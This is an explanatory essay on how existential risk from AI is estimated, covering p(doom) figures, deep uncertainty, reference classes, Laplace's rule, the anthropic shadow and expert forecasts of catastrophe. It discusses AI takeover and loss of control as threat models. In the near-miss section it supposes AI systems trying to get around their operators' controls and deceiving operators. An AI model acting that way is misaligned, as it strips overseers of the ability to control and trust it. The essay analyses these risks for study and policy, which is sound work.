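# Estimating existential risk from AI under deep uncertainty: what data and expert judgement can and cannot show

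## What is being estimated, and what deep uncertainty means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or control over its future. People who work on AI often put a probability on this, informally called p(doom), and their numbers differ enormously. The estimates collected by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all* include 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and a remark from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Researchers also disagree about whether any method could justify such a number, given that the technology does not exist yet and nobody knows how governments and the public will react to it.

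That disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), backed him. In a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

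Much of the criticism concerned the number itself. Gold (2026) pointed out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Yet most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asked what a sensible estimate would look like and quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had called 10% "not unreasonable" while conceding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) had already argued this point in full in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concluding that governments should not act on such figures at all.

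### Outcome, date and condition

Part of the disagreement is about what the number refers to. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, joined the warning with the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes those might be. Extinction means that every human dies. Permanent disempowerment means that people, perhaps billions of them, survive but permanently lose control over their future, for instance to AI systems that nobody can switch off. Both count as existential catastrophes. Forecasting studies often use a different outcome, global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. A global catastrophe may not be existential, because the survivors may rebuild. Permanent disempowerment could happen without anyone dying, so it may not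 count as a global catastrophe.

Public figures rarely distinguish between these outcomes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does so in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), which reserves "x-risk" for extinction by AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but Axios lists that figure alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction. Longterm Wiki summarises the estimates of one alignment researcher, who gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and treated extinction as a separate question.

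To see how much this matters, suppose a forecaster thinks any mass death would happen quickly and holds the following beliefs about AI between now and 2050.

| What AI causes by 2050 | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2% |
| More than 10% of people die and the survivors lose control for good | 3% |
| Few people die but humanity loses control for good | 4% |
| More than 10% of people die and the survivors recover | 6% |
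| None of these | 85% |

She puts the probability of extinction at 2%, of existential catastrophe at 9%, of global catastrophe at 11%, and of at least one of the disasters in the table at 15%. She could honestly give any of the four as her p(doom), and two of them reported side by side would look like estimates from two people who disagree.

Estimates for different outcomes and dates can still conflict, because an event cannot be more probable than a wider event that includes it. Harford reports on a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 5% chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate of "greater than 10%" for the first outcome is incompatible with that forecast.

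Dates are just as easily misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If we assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is a little over 1% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would instead imply about 22% over the decade. The gap is probably wider in Hubinger's case, because he was worried about future systems and, as Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports, called the risk from present models low. Other estimates give no date. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

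Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", but the post that Axios quotes does not contain those words. Adding them turns the figure into a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes something else happens. A person might think proper safeguards are as likely as not, and put the risk at 1% with them and 19% without them. That person's overall estimate would be 10% (half of 1% plus half of 19%). Reporting that 10% as the risk without safeguards would understate the person's actual estimate of that risk by almost half.

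A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone could properly state what an estimate of AI risk is conditional on. The natural baseline for an asteroid is the chance of impact if people do nothing, and for climate change it is emissions with no incentive to cut them. AI has no such baseline, because if people do nothing there is no AI. Companies that do build it will try to make it controllable anyway, since customers want a product that does as they ask. The commenter thought this made probabilities useless here. That seems too strong, because a forecaster can still condition on a specific policy, such as a treaty in force by a given year. But without a natural baseline, "the risk if we carry on as we are" is vaguer for AI than for climate change.

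### Two meanings of probability, two sources of uncertainty

Once the outcome, date and condition are fixed, we still need to explain what a 10% probability could mean for an event that can happen at most once.

A probability can be read as a frequency, the share of similar cases in which an event occurs. An insurer estimates a driver's risk this way, from the accidents of many other drivers. Human extinction has no such set of similar cases. A probability can also be read as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that the event will happen. Philosophers usually explain this with bets. Someone with a 10% degree of belief thinks 10 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a ticket for extinction, so a comparison works better. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability is as confident that it will happen as they are of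 drawing a red ball at random from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones.

Hubinger's "I personally think" marks his figure as a degree of belief. Under the rules of probability, nobody can consistently believe that extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe. But those rules don't determine the starting number, so one person can believe 0.01% and another 90% without either contradicting themselves. Over many questions, a forecaster's beliefs can still be compared with frequencies, to see whether events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. This match is called calibration, and nobody can check it on extinctions.

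Listeners may not interpret a stated probability as a degree of belief. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while the public hears it much as it would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

Uncertainty also has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, as with a die that nobody has thrown yet. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with a die that has already landed under a cup. A single percentage doesn't show how much of each it reflects. Suppose one forecaster thinks alignment is either manageable or hopeless, gives "hopeless" a 10% chance, and expects everyone to die if it is. Another thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a fatal accident, whatever anyone learns beforehand.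 Both give 10%, but research could move the first forecaster's estimate towards 0% or 100%, so waiting for it has great value. Research would not change the second forecaster's estimate, and the only way to avoid the risk would be not to build superintelligence.

### Deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight made a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities, as at a roulette table. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes Knight's uncertainty as a situation in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them.

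Deep uncertainty is a broader idea, which Robert Lempert and colleagues put into its standard form in 2003 and which people who plan for climate change and large infrastructure now use widely. It exists, in the version in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on:

1. the right model of how the main forces in a system relate to one another,
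2. the probability distributions for the key variables in that model, or
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

AI risk plausibly meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty. Specialists disagree about the model, because they dispute whether training tends to produce systems that seek power. Those who share a model still assign different probabilities to its inputs. They also value the outcomes differently. Some count only the people who would die, while others, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it also prevents all future lives.

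The "or" in the definition means that parties can be deeply uncertain either because nobody knows or because several of them are sure and contradict each other. For example, a government that has to listen to both Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99%, and LeCun, who disagrees, is deeply uncertain even though Yampolskiy himself is hardly uncertain at all.

In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel say that uncertainty cannot be treated probabilistically when it concerns the structure of a model or when experts cannot agree on probabilities. They quote the policy analyst Edward Quade, who called ordinary random variation "among the least of our worries". Many Bayesians would disagree that such uncertainty cannot be treated probabilistically, because they treat all uncertainty as degrees of belief, and a person can always be pressed to give a probability.

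Deep uncertainty is different from low probability, though people often confuse the two. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The resulting probability is very small but well supported. An estimate for AI may be a thousand times larger and have far weaker support, and readers couldn't tell this from the percentage alone.

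The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term radical uncertainty for a condition worse than Knight's, in which people have not even thought of what might happen. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Liver damage from a new drug is in the first group, because doctors know what it looks like but not how often this drug causes it. A radiological car bomb in central Atlanta is in the second, and a US government programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from one. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of the danger from frontier AI may still be unimagined, and that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when nobody can list the outcomes.

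Applying this objection to Hubinger's claim takes some care, because anyone can state the outcome "AI kills all humans", but nobody can list all the routes to it. The objection is therefore strongest against methods that add up the probabilities of known routes, since the total omits the unknown ones. A forecaster who judges the outcome directly can avoid this omission only by including an allowance for unknown routes, and no evidence determines how large that allowance should be.

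### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments' use of p(doom). They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, or to p(doom) as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A government that imposes costs on people because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from the frequency of past cases, from a model that both sides trust, or from a proven record of good judgement.
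3. No set of past cases resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency.
4. No trusted model yields the probability.
5. No forecaster has a proven record at judging risks of this kind.
6. So probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI should not guide public policy.

The argument starts from a principle in political philosophy that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models.

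Narayanan and Kapoor grant that, when risks are estimated from past cases, AI differs from more familiar risks only in degree. Every such estimate needs a reference class, a set of earlier cases that the analyst treats as similar, and no class is uniquely correct. For car accidents, the choice of class might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main sources of uncertainty, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

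A good enough model can estimate a probability without past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts can be modelled almost this well because they are purely physical. The unknowns in AI, by contrast, concern technological progress and governance. Some attempts at a model, such as estimating the computation an AI would need from guesses about the human brain, do not address loss of control.

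The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. In geopolitics, a good track record can be a fair reason to trust a forecast that the forecaster cannot explain. But a record of calling elections well would not make anyone believe the same forecaster's unexplained prediction that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary track records are barely affected by whether a forecaster overestimates very rare risks, and that forecasts spanning decades take too long to score.

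They present the three ways as the only ones known, so the argument would fail if someone found a fourth or gave a good enough example of any of the three. A critic could also attack the opening step by arguing that governments often have to act before anyone can justify a probability to everybody.

The conclusion leaves the size of the risk open. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that governments reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Another commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and a sound policy should also work if the risk is high. The objection seems right as far as the six steps go. The case against restrictions needs separate premises, and the one Narayanan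 and Kapoor offer here is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom.

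## Historical data and the choice of comparison class

The frequency of past cases looks like the most objective of the three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. With AI, the first difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of cases to count.

Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies differ between them. A man who smokes and runs marathons has one chance of a heart attack as a smoker and another as a runner. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every useful account of probability, including those that don't define probabilities as frequencies. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief guided by evidence still has to decide which past cases are evidence. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The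 man's risk given that he smokes and his risk given that he runs are then different quantities that don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one the man should act on.

### Candidate classes for advanced AI

An analyst could compare advanced AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity. Suppose the analyst counts twenty of them. None caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero.

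People who worry about losing control of AI prefer to compare it with a more capable species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* evaluates 29,400 vertebrate species and puts the number lost since 1900 at about 543. At the background rate of the last two million years, only nine would disappear between 1900 and 2050. Sharing a planet with industrial humans has therefore been very dangerous by natural standards, although just over 98% of the species survive.

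Narrowing the comparison class from vertebrates to other human species gives a much higher estimate of risk, because all the other human species are extinct. They competed with our species for control, which most vertebrates do not. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that our own lineage probably drove some of these species extinct.

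AI also belongs to the class of technologies that people have predicted would cause disaster. Every past prediction that a technology would wipe out humanity has failed so far. If smaller disasters count, some warnings were right, such as the engineers' warning that the space shuttle Challenger's seals could fail in the cold. Failed predictions are hard to interpret. Warnings led programmers to repair a great deal of software before the year 2000, so the lack of major failures on New Year's Day could mean that the warnings were wrong or that the repairs worked.

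| Class | Record | Frequency of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 0 of 20 (the analyst's count) | 0% |
| Vertebrate species living alongside industrial humans | About 543 of 29,400 since 1900 | Just under 2% |
| Other human species living alongside ours | None left | Near 100% |
| Technologies that people predicted would end humanity | No prediction has come true | 0% |

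Defenders of forecasting reasonably reply that good forecasters never rely on a single comparison class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but forecasters could still compare the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Tetlock thinks forecasters can handle even the collapse of the Soviet Union this way.

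Suppose an analyst averages two classes from the table. The estimate is about 1% if technologies get 99% of the weight and other human species get 1%, and about 10% if the split is 90% to 10%. The weights determine the result, and choosing them requires judging whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or a rival. People who disagree about AI risk already disagree about that question.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many individual predictions at once, as an insurer does. These tools cannot solve it for an individual case, such as extinction by AI.

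### What a record without disasters proves

Two of the classes in the table have a frequency of zero, but that doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the chance of disaster is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often look for the largest p at which a clean record would still occur at least 5% of the time. This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

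AI research has been a named field since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n is 70 and the upper bound is about 4% a year. At that rate, humanity would have little more than a 1% chance of surviving the next century. Seventy years without extinction are therefore compatible both with AI being harmless and with AI being almost certain to kill everyone within a hundred years.

To get an estimate rather than an upper bound, people sometimes use a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n years without a disaster, the chance of a first one next year is 1/(n + 2) under this rule. For AI, n is 70, so the rule gives 1/72, or about 1.4%, for next year and 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years.

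This is close to Hubinger's "greater than 10%" for the next decade, but it doesn't support his estimate. The hard disk drive also dates from 1956 and has not caused extinction, so Laplace's rule gives it the same 12% chance of doing so by 2036. The figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption that, before the first year of evidence, every value of p from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of extinction in the first year. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that in most of science a poor starting assumption matters little because later evidence corrects it. For existential risk there is very little later evidence, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

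The estimate also depends on when the record begins, and choosing a start date is another way of choosing a reference class. If someone counts only systems that can work for hours without supervision, and dates them from three years ago, Laplace's rule gives a 71% chance of extinction in the next decade.

The same kind of reasoning works very well when the record is long enough. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to put an upper bound on the risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined. They assumed that the yearly risk is constant and that our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about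 two million years ago, tightens the second bound to 1 in 870,000. These results fit the fossil record of other mammals and the survival times of other human species, whose median is around 620,000 years.

One advantage of this method is that it works without a list of hazards, because our ancestors survived supervolcanoes, asteroids and any natural dangers nobody has identified yet.

But the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nobody faced advanced AI during those 200,000 years, so human survival over that period is not evidence that AI is safe. The bound is still useful for natural hazards that modern life has made worse because, unlike AI, they have a natural level of risk with which higher estimates can be compared. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease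 above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. Their main illustration uses President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural extinction risk. The comparison is useful, but it relies on Kennedy's impression and an assumed 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. They acknowledge that evaluating human-made risks "relies far more on speculation".

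### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

A disaster that has never happened may have smaller versions that have, and researchers have tried to extrapolate from small events to large ones with human violence, much as astronomers do with asteroids. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) fitted curves to the death tolls of 13,274 attacks between 1968 and 2007. They estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 occurring since 1968 at 11–35%, which suggests that 9/11 was unusual but consistent with the pattern of smaller attacks.

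The result held for three different types of curve. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, found this convincing but stressed how wide the confidence intervals were. Clauset and Woodard drew the general lesson that the worldwide pattern of death tolls is remarkably smooth, even though individual attacks depend on all sorts of accidents. They concluded in their *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) that the frequency of much less severe events may be enough to estimate the chance of large ones accurately. This is about the strongest argument there is for extrapolating to disasters caused by people.

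In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend to extinction and gets a 3 in a billion chance over the next 50 years, but advises readers not to take the number very seriously.

The trend is a power law, so the chance of an attack killing at least x people falls as x to the power −k. If k is 1, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are ten times rarer. Ten billion deaths, somewhat more than everyone alive, is ten million times as many as a thousand, so an attack that kills at least ten billion people is less likely than one that kills at least a thousand by a factor of 10 to the power 7k.

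- If k is 1.0, an attack that kills a thousand people has a 1 in 10 million chance of being one that kills everyone.
- If k is 1.4, that chance is about 1 in 6 billion, which is some 600 times smaller.

Within the range of the data, the same difference in k matters little. Between a hundred deaths and a thousand, it changes the answer by a factor of 2.5, which an analyst with data on only a few large attacks could easily miss. Extrapolation compounds this error seven times, once for each tenfold increase in deaths. titotal notes that the exponent in the terrorism data moved between 1.5 and 3 over time. Over the same extrapolation, a difference of 1.5 changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

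This also assumes that the line stays straight. titotal points out that the trend holds over about three orders of magnitude, while the extrapolation covers another seven, and that a very slight downward bend would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller. The line could also bend upward if a new weapon made very large attacks easier. Mohler noted that the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack depends on the weapon, at 37% for explosives and 12% for firearms. Killing ten billion people would require neither of these but something like an engineered disease, and the record of bombings and shootings provides little evidence of how often people will use one.

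Extrapolation works for asteroids because the same physics applies to large and small rocks. An AI takeover would probably not be a larger version of a self-driving car crash. titotal thinks there have been too few deaths from AI to fit a good trend, and that a fitted trend would probably give an extremely low risk of extinction. That figure would describe the systems that caused those deaths, but the systems people worry about don't exist yet.

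### Can survivors trust their own record?

All these records come from a planet where humanity survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes them misleading, because nobody could find humanity's extinction in their own past.

The simplest model in Ćirković and colleagues' paper has a single possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, which occurs with probability P and which humanity survives with probability Q. For someone who knows only that humanity survived, the probability that an eruption occurred is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this is 1/11, so survivors who rely on their own history would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically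 based probability estimates". If they are right, seventy years without extinction by AI are no evidence of safety.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. If Q is still one tenth, a planet that has lasted eleven periods and seen one eruption might be dangerous, with P at 1/2, or calmer, with P at 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues are right that a dangerous planet that survives eleven periods will typically have seen about one eruption. But only about 1 in 700 dangerous planets would survive that long, compared with 39% of calmer ones. The chance of surviving with exactly one eruption is about 3.9% on a calmer planet and 0.05% on a dangerous one. The history therefore favours the lower value of P by about 70 to 1, and the observed frequency of one in eleven is a good guide.

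A defender of the shadow could object that the inhabitants aren't entitled to use this calculation because they were bound to find that they had survived, just as someone fishing with a wide-holed net is bound to catch only big fish and learns nothing about the small ones. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who watches Earth and would still have been there if everyone on Earth had died. The Martian can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human with all the Martian's information would know only one additional thing, "I am the human". This has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so the human should reach the same conclusion.

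The argument seems right to the extent that "I am the human" is irrelevant. Thomas acknowledges that the full analysis depends on how people should reason from facts about their own place in the world, which philosophers disagree about. *A Pin and a Balloon*, published before Thomas's paper, defends the anthropic shadow against several earlier objections.

The answer makes little difference here. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound on natural extinction against several versions of the bias. In the simplest version, where the ability to do science arrives by chance, the bound never changes by more than a factor of two. The bound fails only if science almost has to arrive late, which they find implausible. For AI, the clean record is weak evidence if Thomas is right and worthless if Ćirković and colleagues are right, and neither result gives a usable number. The shadow also applies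 only to outcomes that leave no observers. If AI had taken permanent control of humanity in an earlier decade, people would still be alive to observe it.

### Incidents and near misses

If disasters are too rare to count, near misses may be more informative. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to include them in estimates. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would probably contain no hits, and an analyst who counted only hits would underestimate the risk. Counting asteroids that passed close by would help correct this.

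Near misses help astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit Earth because geometry gives the ratio of near misses to hits. Ignoring gravity, about a hundred asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that hits, because a circle ten times as wide has a hundred times the area. An astronomer who sees fifty such passes in a century can infer a rate of about one hit every two hundred years, even without having seen a hit.

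Nothing similar connects AI incidents to AI catastrophes. A register might list 1,000 cases in a year of AI systems trying to get around their operators' controls, all caught before they did serious harm. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of such cases could still end in catastrophe. At that rate, 1,000 cases a year would mean a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. Someone who knew only that one year had passed without a catastrophe would get the same bound. The near misses don't change this bound unless the analyst can independently estimate how many such cases turn into catastrophes.

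Incident records can still answer narrower questions. A single well-documented case refutes the claim that AI systems never deceive their operators. If investigators also know how many tasks a system carried out, they can estimate how often it fails in a particular way and how often a safeguard catches the failure. Without that total, a rising number of incidents might only mean that more people are using AI or reporting its failures. These findings describe present systems, and how far they apply to later ones is a matter of judgement.

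### How reviewers rate the historical methods

Beard and colleagues looked at 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards and rated the methods behind them. They rated extrapolation from data, together with simple models that rely on historical frequencies, Low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, and High only for ease of use.

Beard and colleagues describe two groups that used the same simple model to estimate the chance that risky influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. For AI, Beard and colleagues mention one attempt, by Yampolskiy, to apply past frequencies to system failures, and it did not produce a probability. Every source in their review that discussed the threat from AI relied at least partly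 on opinion.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that most of the surveyed claims don't measure existential risk. An existential catastrophe has to exceed some threshold of severity, which Beard and colleagues set at the collapse of civilisation. An analyst therefore has to study what would happen to the survivors of a nuclear war as well as the probability of the war itself. This makes historical data even less helpful, because nobody has records of how a modern civilisation copes with losing most of its people.

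Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results in the ratings were the hardest to use. Beard and colleagues accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original review suggests some easy ways to start, such as stating how uncertain an estimate is and explaining the reasoning behind it.

Baum also said that analysts should ask whether they need a number. If a measure reduces the risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Keeping a register of AI incidents, for example, has almost no downside. But a ban on training more powerful systems would have a large one, which would be hard to justify if the risk were tiny. A government considering a ban would therefore find a probability useful, but past frequencies can't supply it.

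## Future capabilities and the reactions of governments and the public

Past frequencies are of little help in estimating AI risk, partly because the risk is still changing. Whether future systems cause a catastrophe will depend on what companies, governments and voters do when danger appears. Other hazards share part of this problem. For example, titotal points out that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that humanity would deflect a dinosaur-killing asteroid. With AI, the hazard itself also depends on human decisions, because companies choose which systems to build and governments can stop them.

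### Three disputes about the technology

The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out three questions that underlie much of the disagreement about future AI, along with the evidence that might answer them. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed and checked the work.

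One dispute is whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Developers have improved AI largely by training similar systems with more data and computing power. Optimists note that performance has risen predictably as these inputs grew by several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for the improvement to stop at any particular size. Sceptics think current systems lack something that more data can't supply, such as an understanding of cause and effect. They also worry that developers will run out of high-quality human text, perhaps by 2032.

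Sarma and colleagues would test whether systems from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems that need causal reasoning or many steps. Higher benchmark scores won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. If the systems remain brittle despite the extra computing power, the sceptics' case gets stronger. But researchers still have no agreed way to tell real generalisation from a sophisticated reworking of the training data.

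People also disagree about how quickly AGI would spread through the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, whereas electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. If AI has little effect on national statistics for some years, adoption could be slow or a large change could be in its early stages. Users' impressions are a poor guide to how much AI improves productivity. In a trial of early-2025 tools by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues suspect that nobody will be able to settle the dispute about the speed of adoption until much more capable systems are subject to regulation, liability and the habits of large organisations.

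The remaining dispute is about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Some think that AI systems able to do AI research might compress years of progress into weeks. Others expect continuous improvement over several years, or think that shortages of hardware, data or new ideas would stretch it over a decade or more. The most direct evidence would be the share of leading AI research that AI systems carry out. AI companies have the best records of this share, but they usually keep them private and have reasons to exaggerate it. A rising share would not necessarily mean faster progress, because companies may need more automation just to maintain the present pace.

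The answers also affect how much warning governments get. If capabilities improve quickly inside companies but spread slowly outside them, officials may see very little of this progress before a company decides to deploy a dangerous system.

### Risk as a sum over possible futures

With only two possible answers to each question, there are already eight different futures. The overall risk is the chance of each future multiplied by the chance of catastrophe within it, added up over all of them:

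P(catastrophe) = P(future 1) × P(catastrophe in future 1) + P(future 2) × P(catastrophe in future 2) + …

Consistent beliefs must satisfy this equation, as long as the futures don't overlap and together they cover every possibility. The equation doesn't supply any of the numbers, but it shows that two people can disagree about the total because they expect different technology, different consequences from the same technology, or both.

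The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) and members of the public about particular futures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, killing more than 10% of people, under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall estimates from the same wave.

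| Median expert's estimate of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert attributes about 67% of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

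A smaller change in capabilities has a smaller effect. The institute also asks four leading AI models for forecasts. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

The table does not give a single consistent chance of rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possible futures, the 2100 figures would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, the 2050 figures 25%, and the 2030 figures about 24%. No single forecaster could consistently hold all three, because the scenarios concern progress by 2030 whichever year the forecast runs to.

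This doesn't mean the experts made a mistake. Futures between slow and rapid are also possible, and each figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The middle expert may be a different person for each question, so the medians need not obey the equation even if every expert does. Suppose three forecasters consider only two futures:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
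|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Forecaster C | 90% | 4% | 40% | 36.4% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 3% |

Each forecaster is consistent, but putting the medians into the equation gives 6%, twice the median overall risk. LEAP's medians should therefore be read as summaries of the panel's answers to each question, not as one person's view of the future.

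### Whether warnings would bring protection

LEAP forecasters with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to mandatory protections first.

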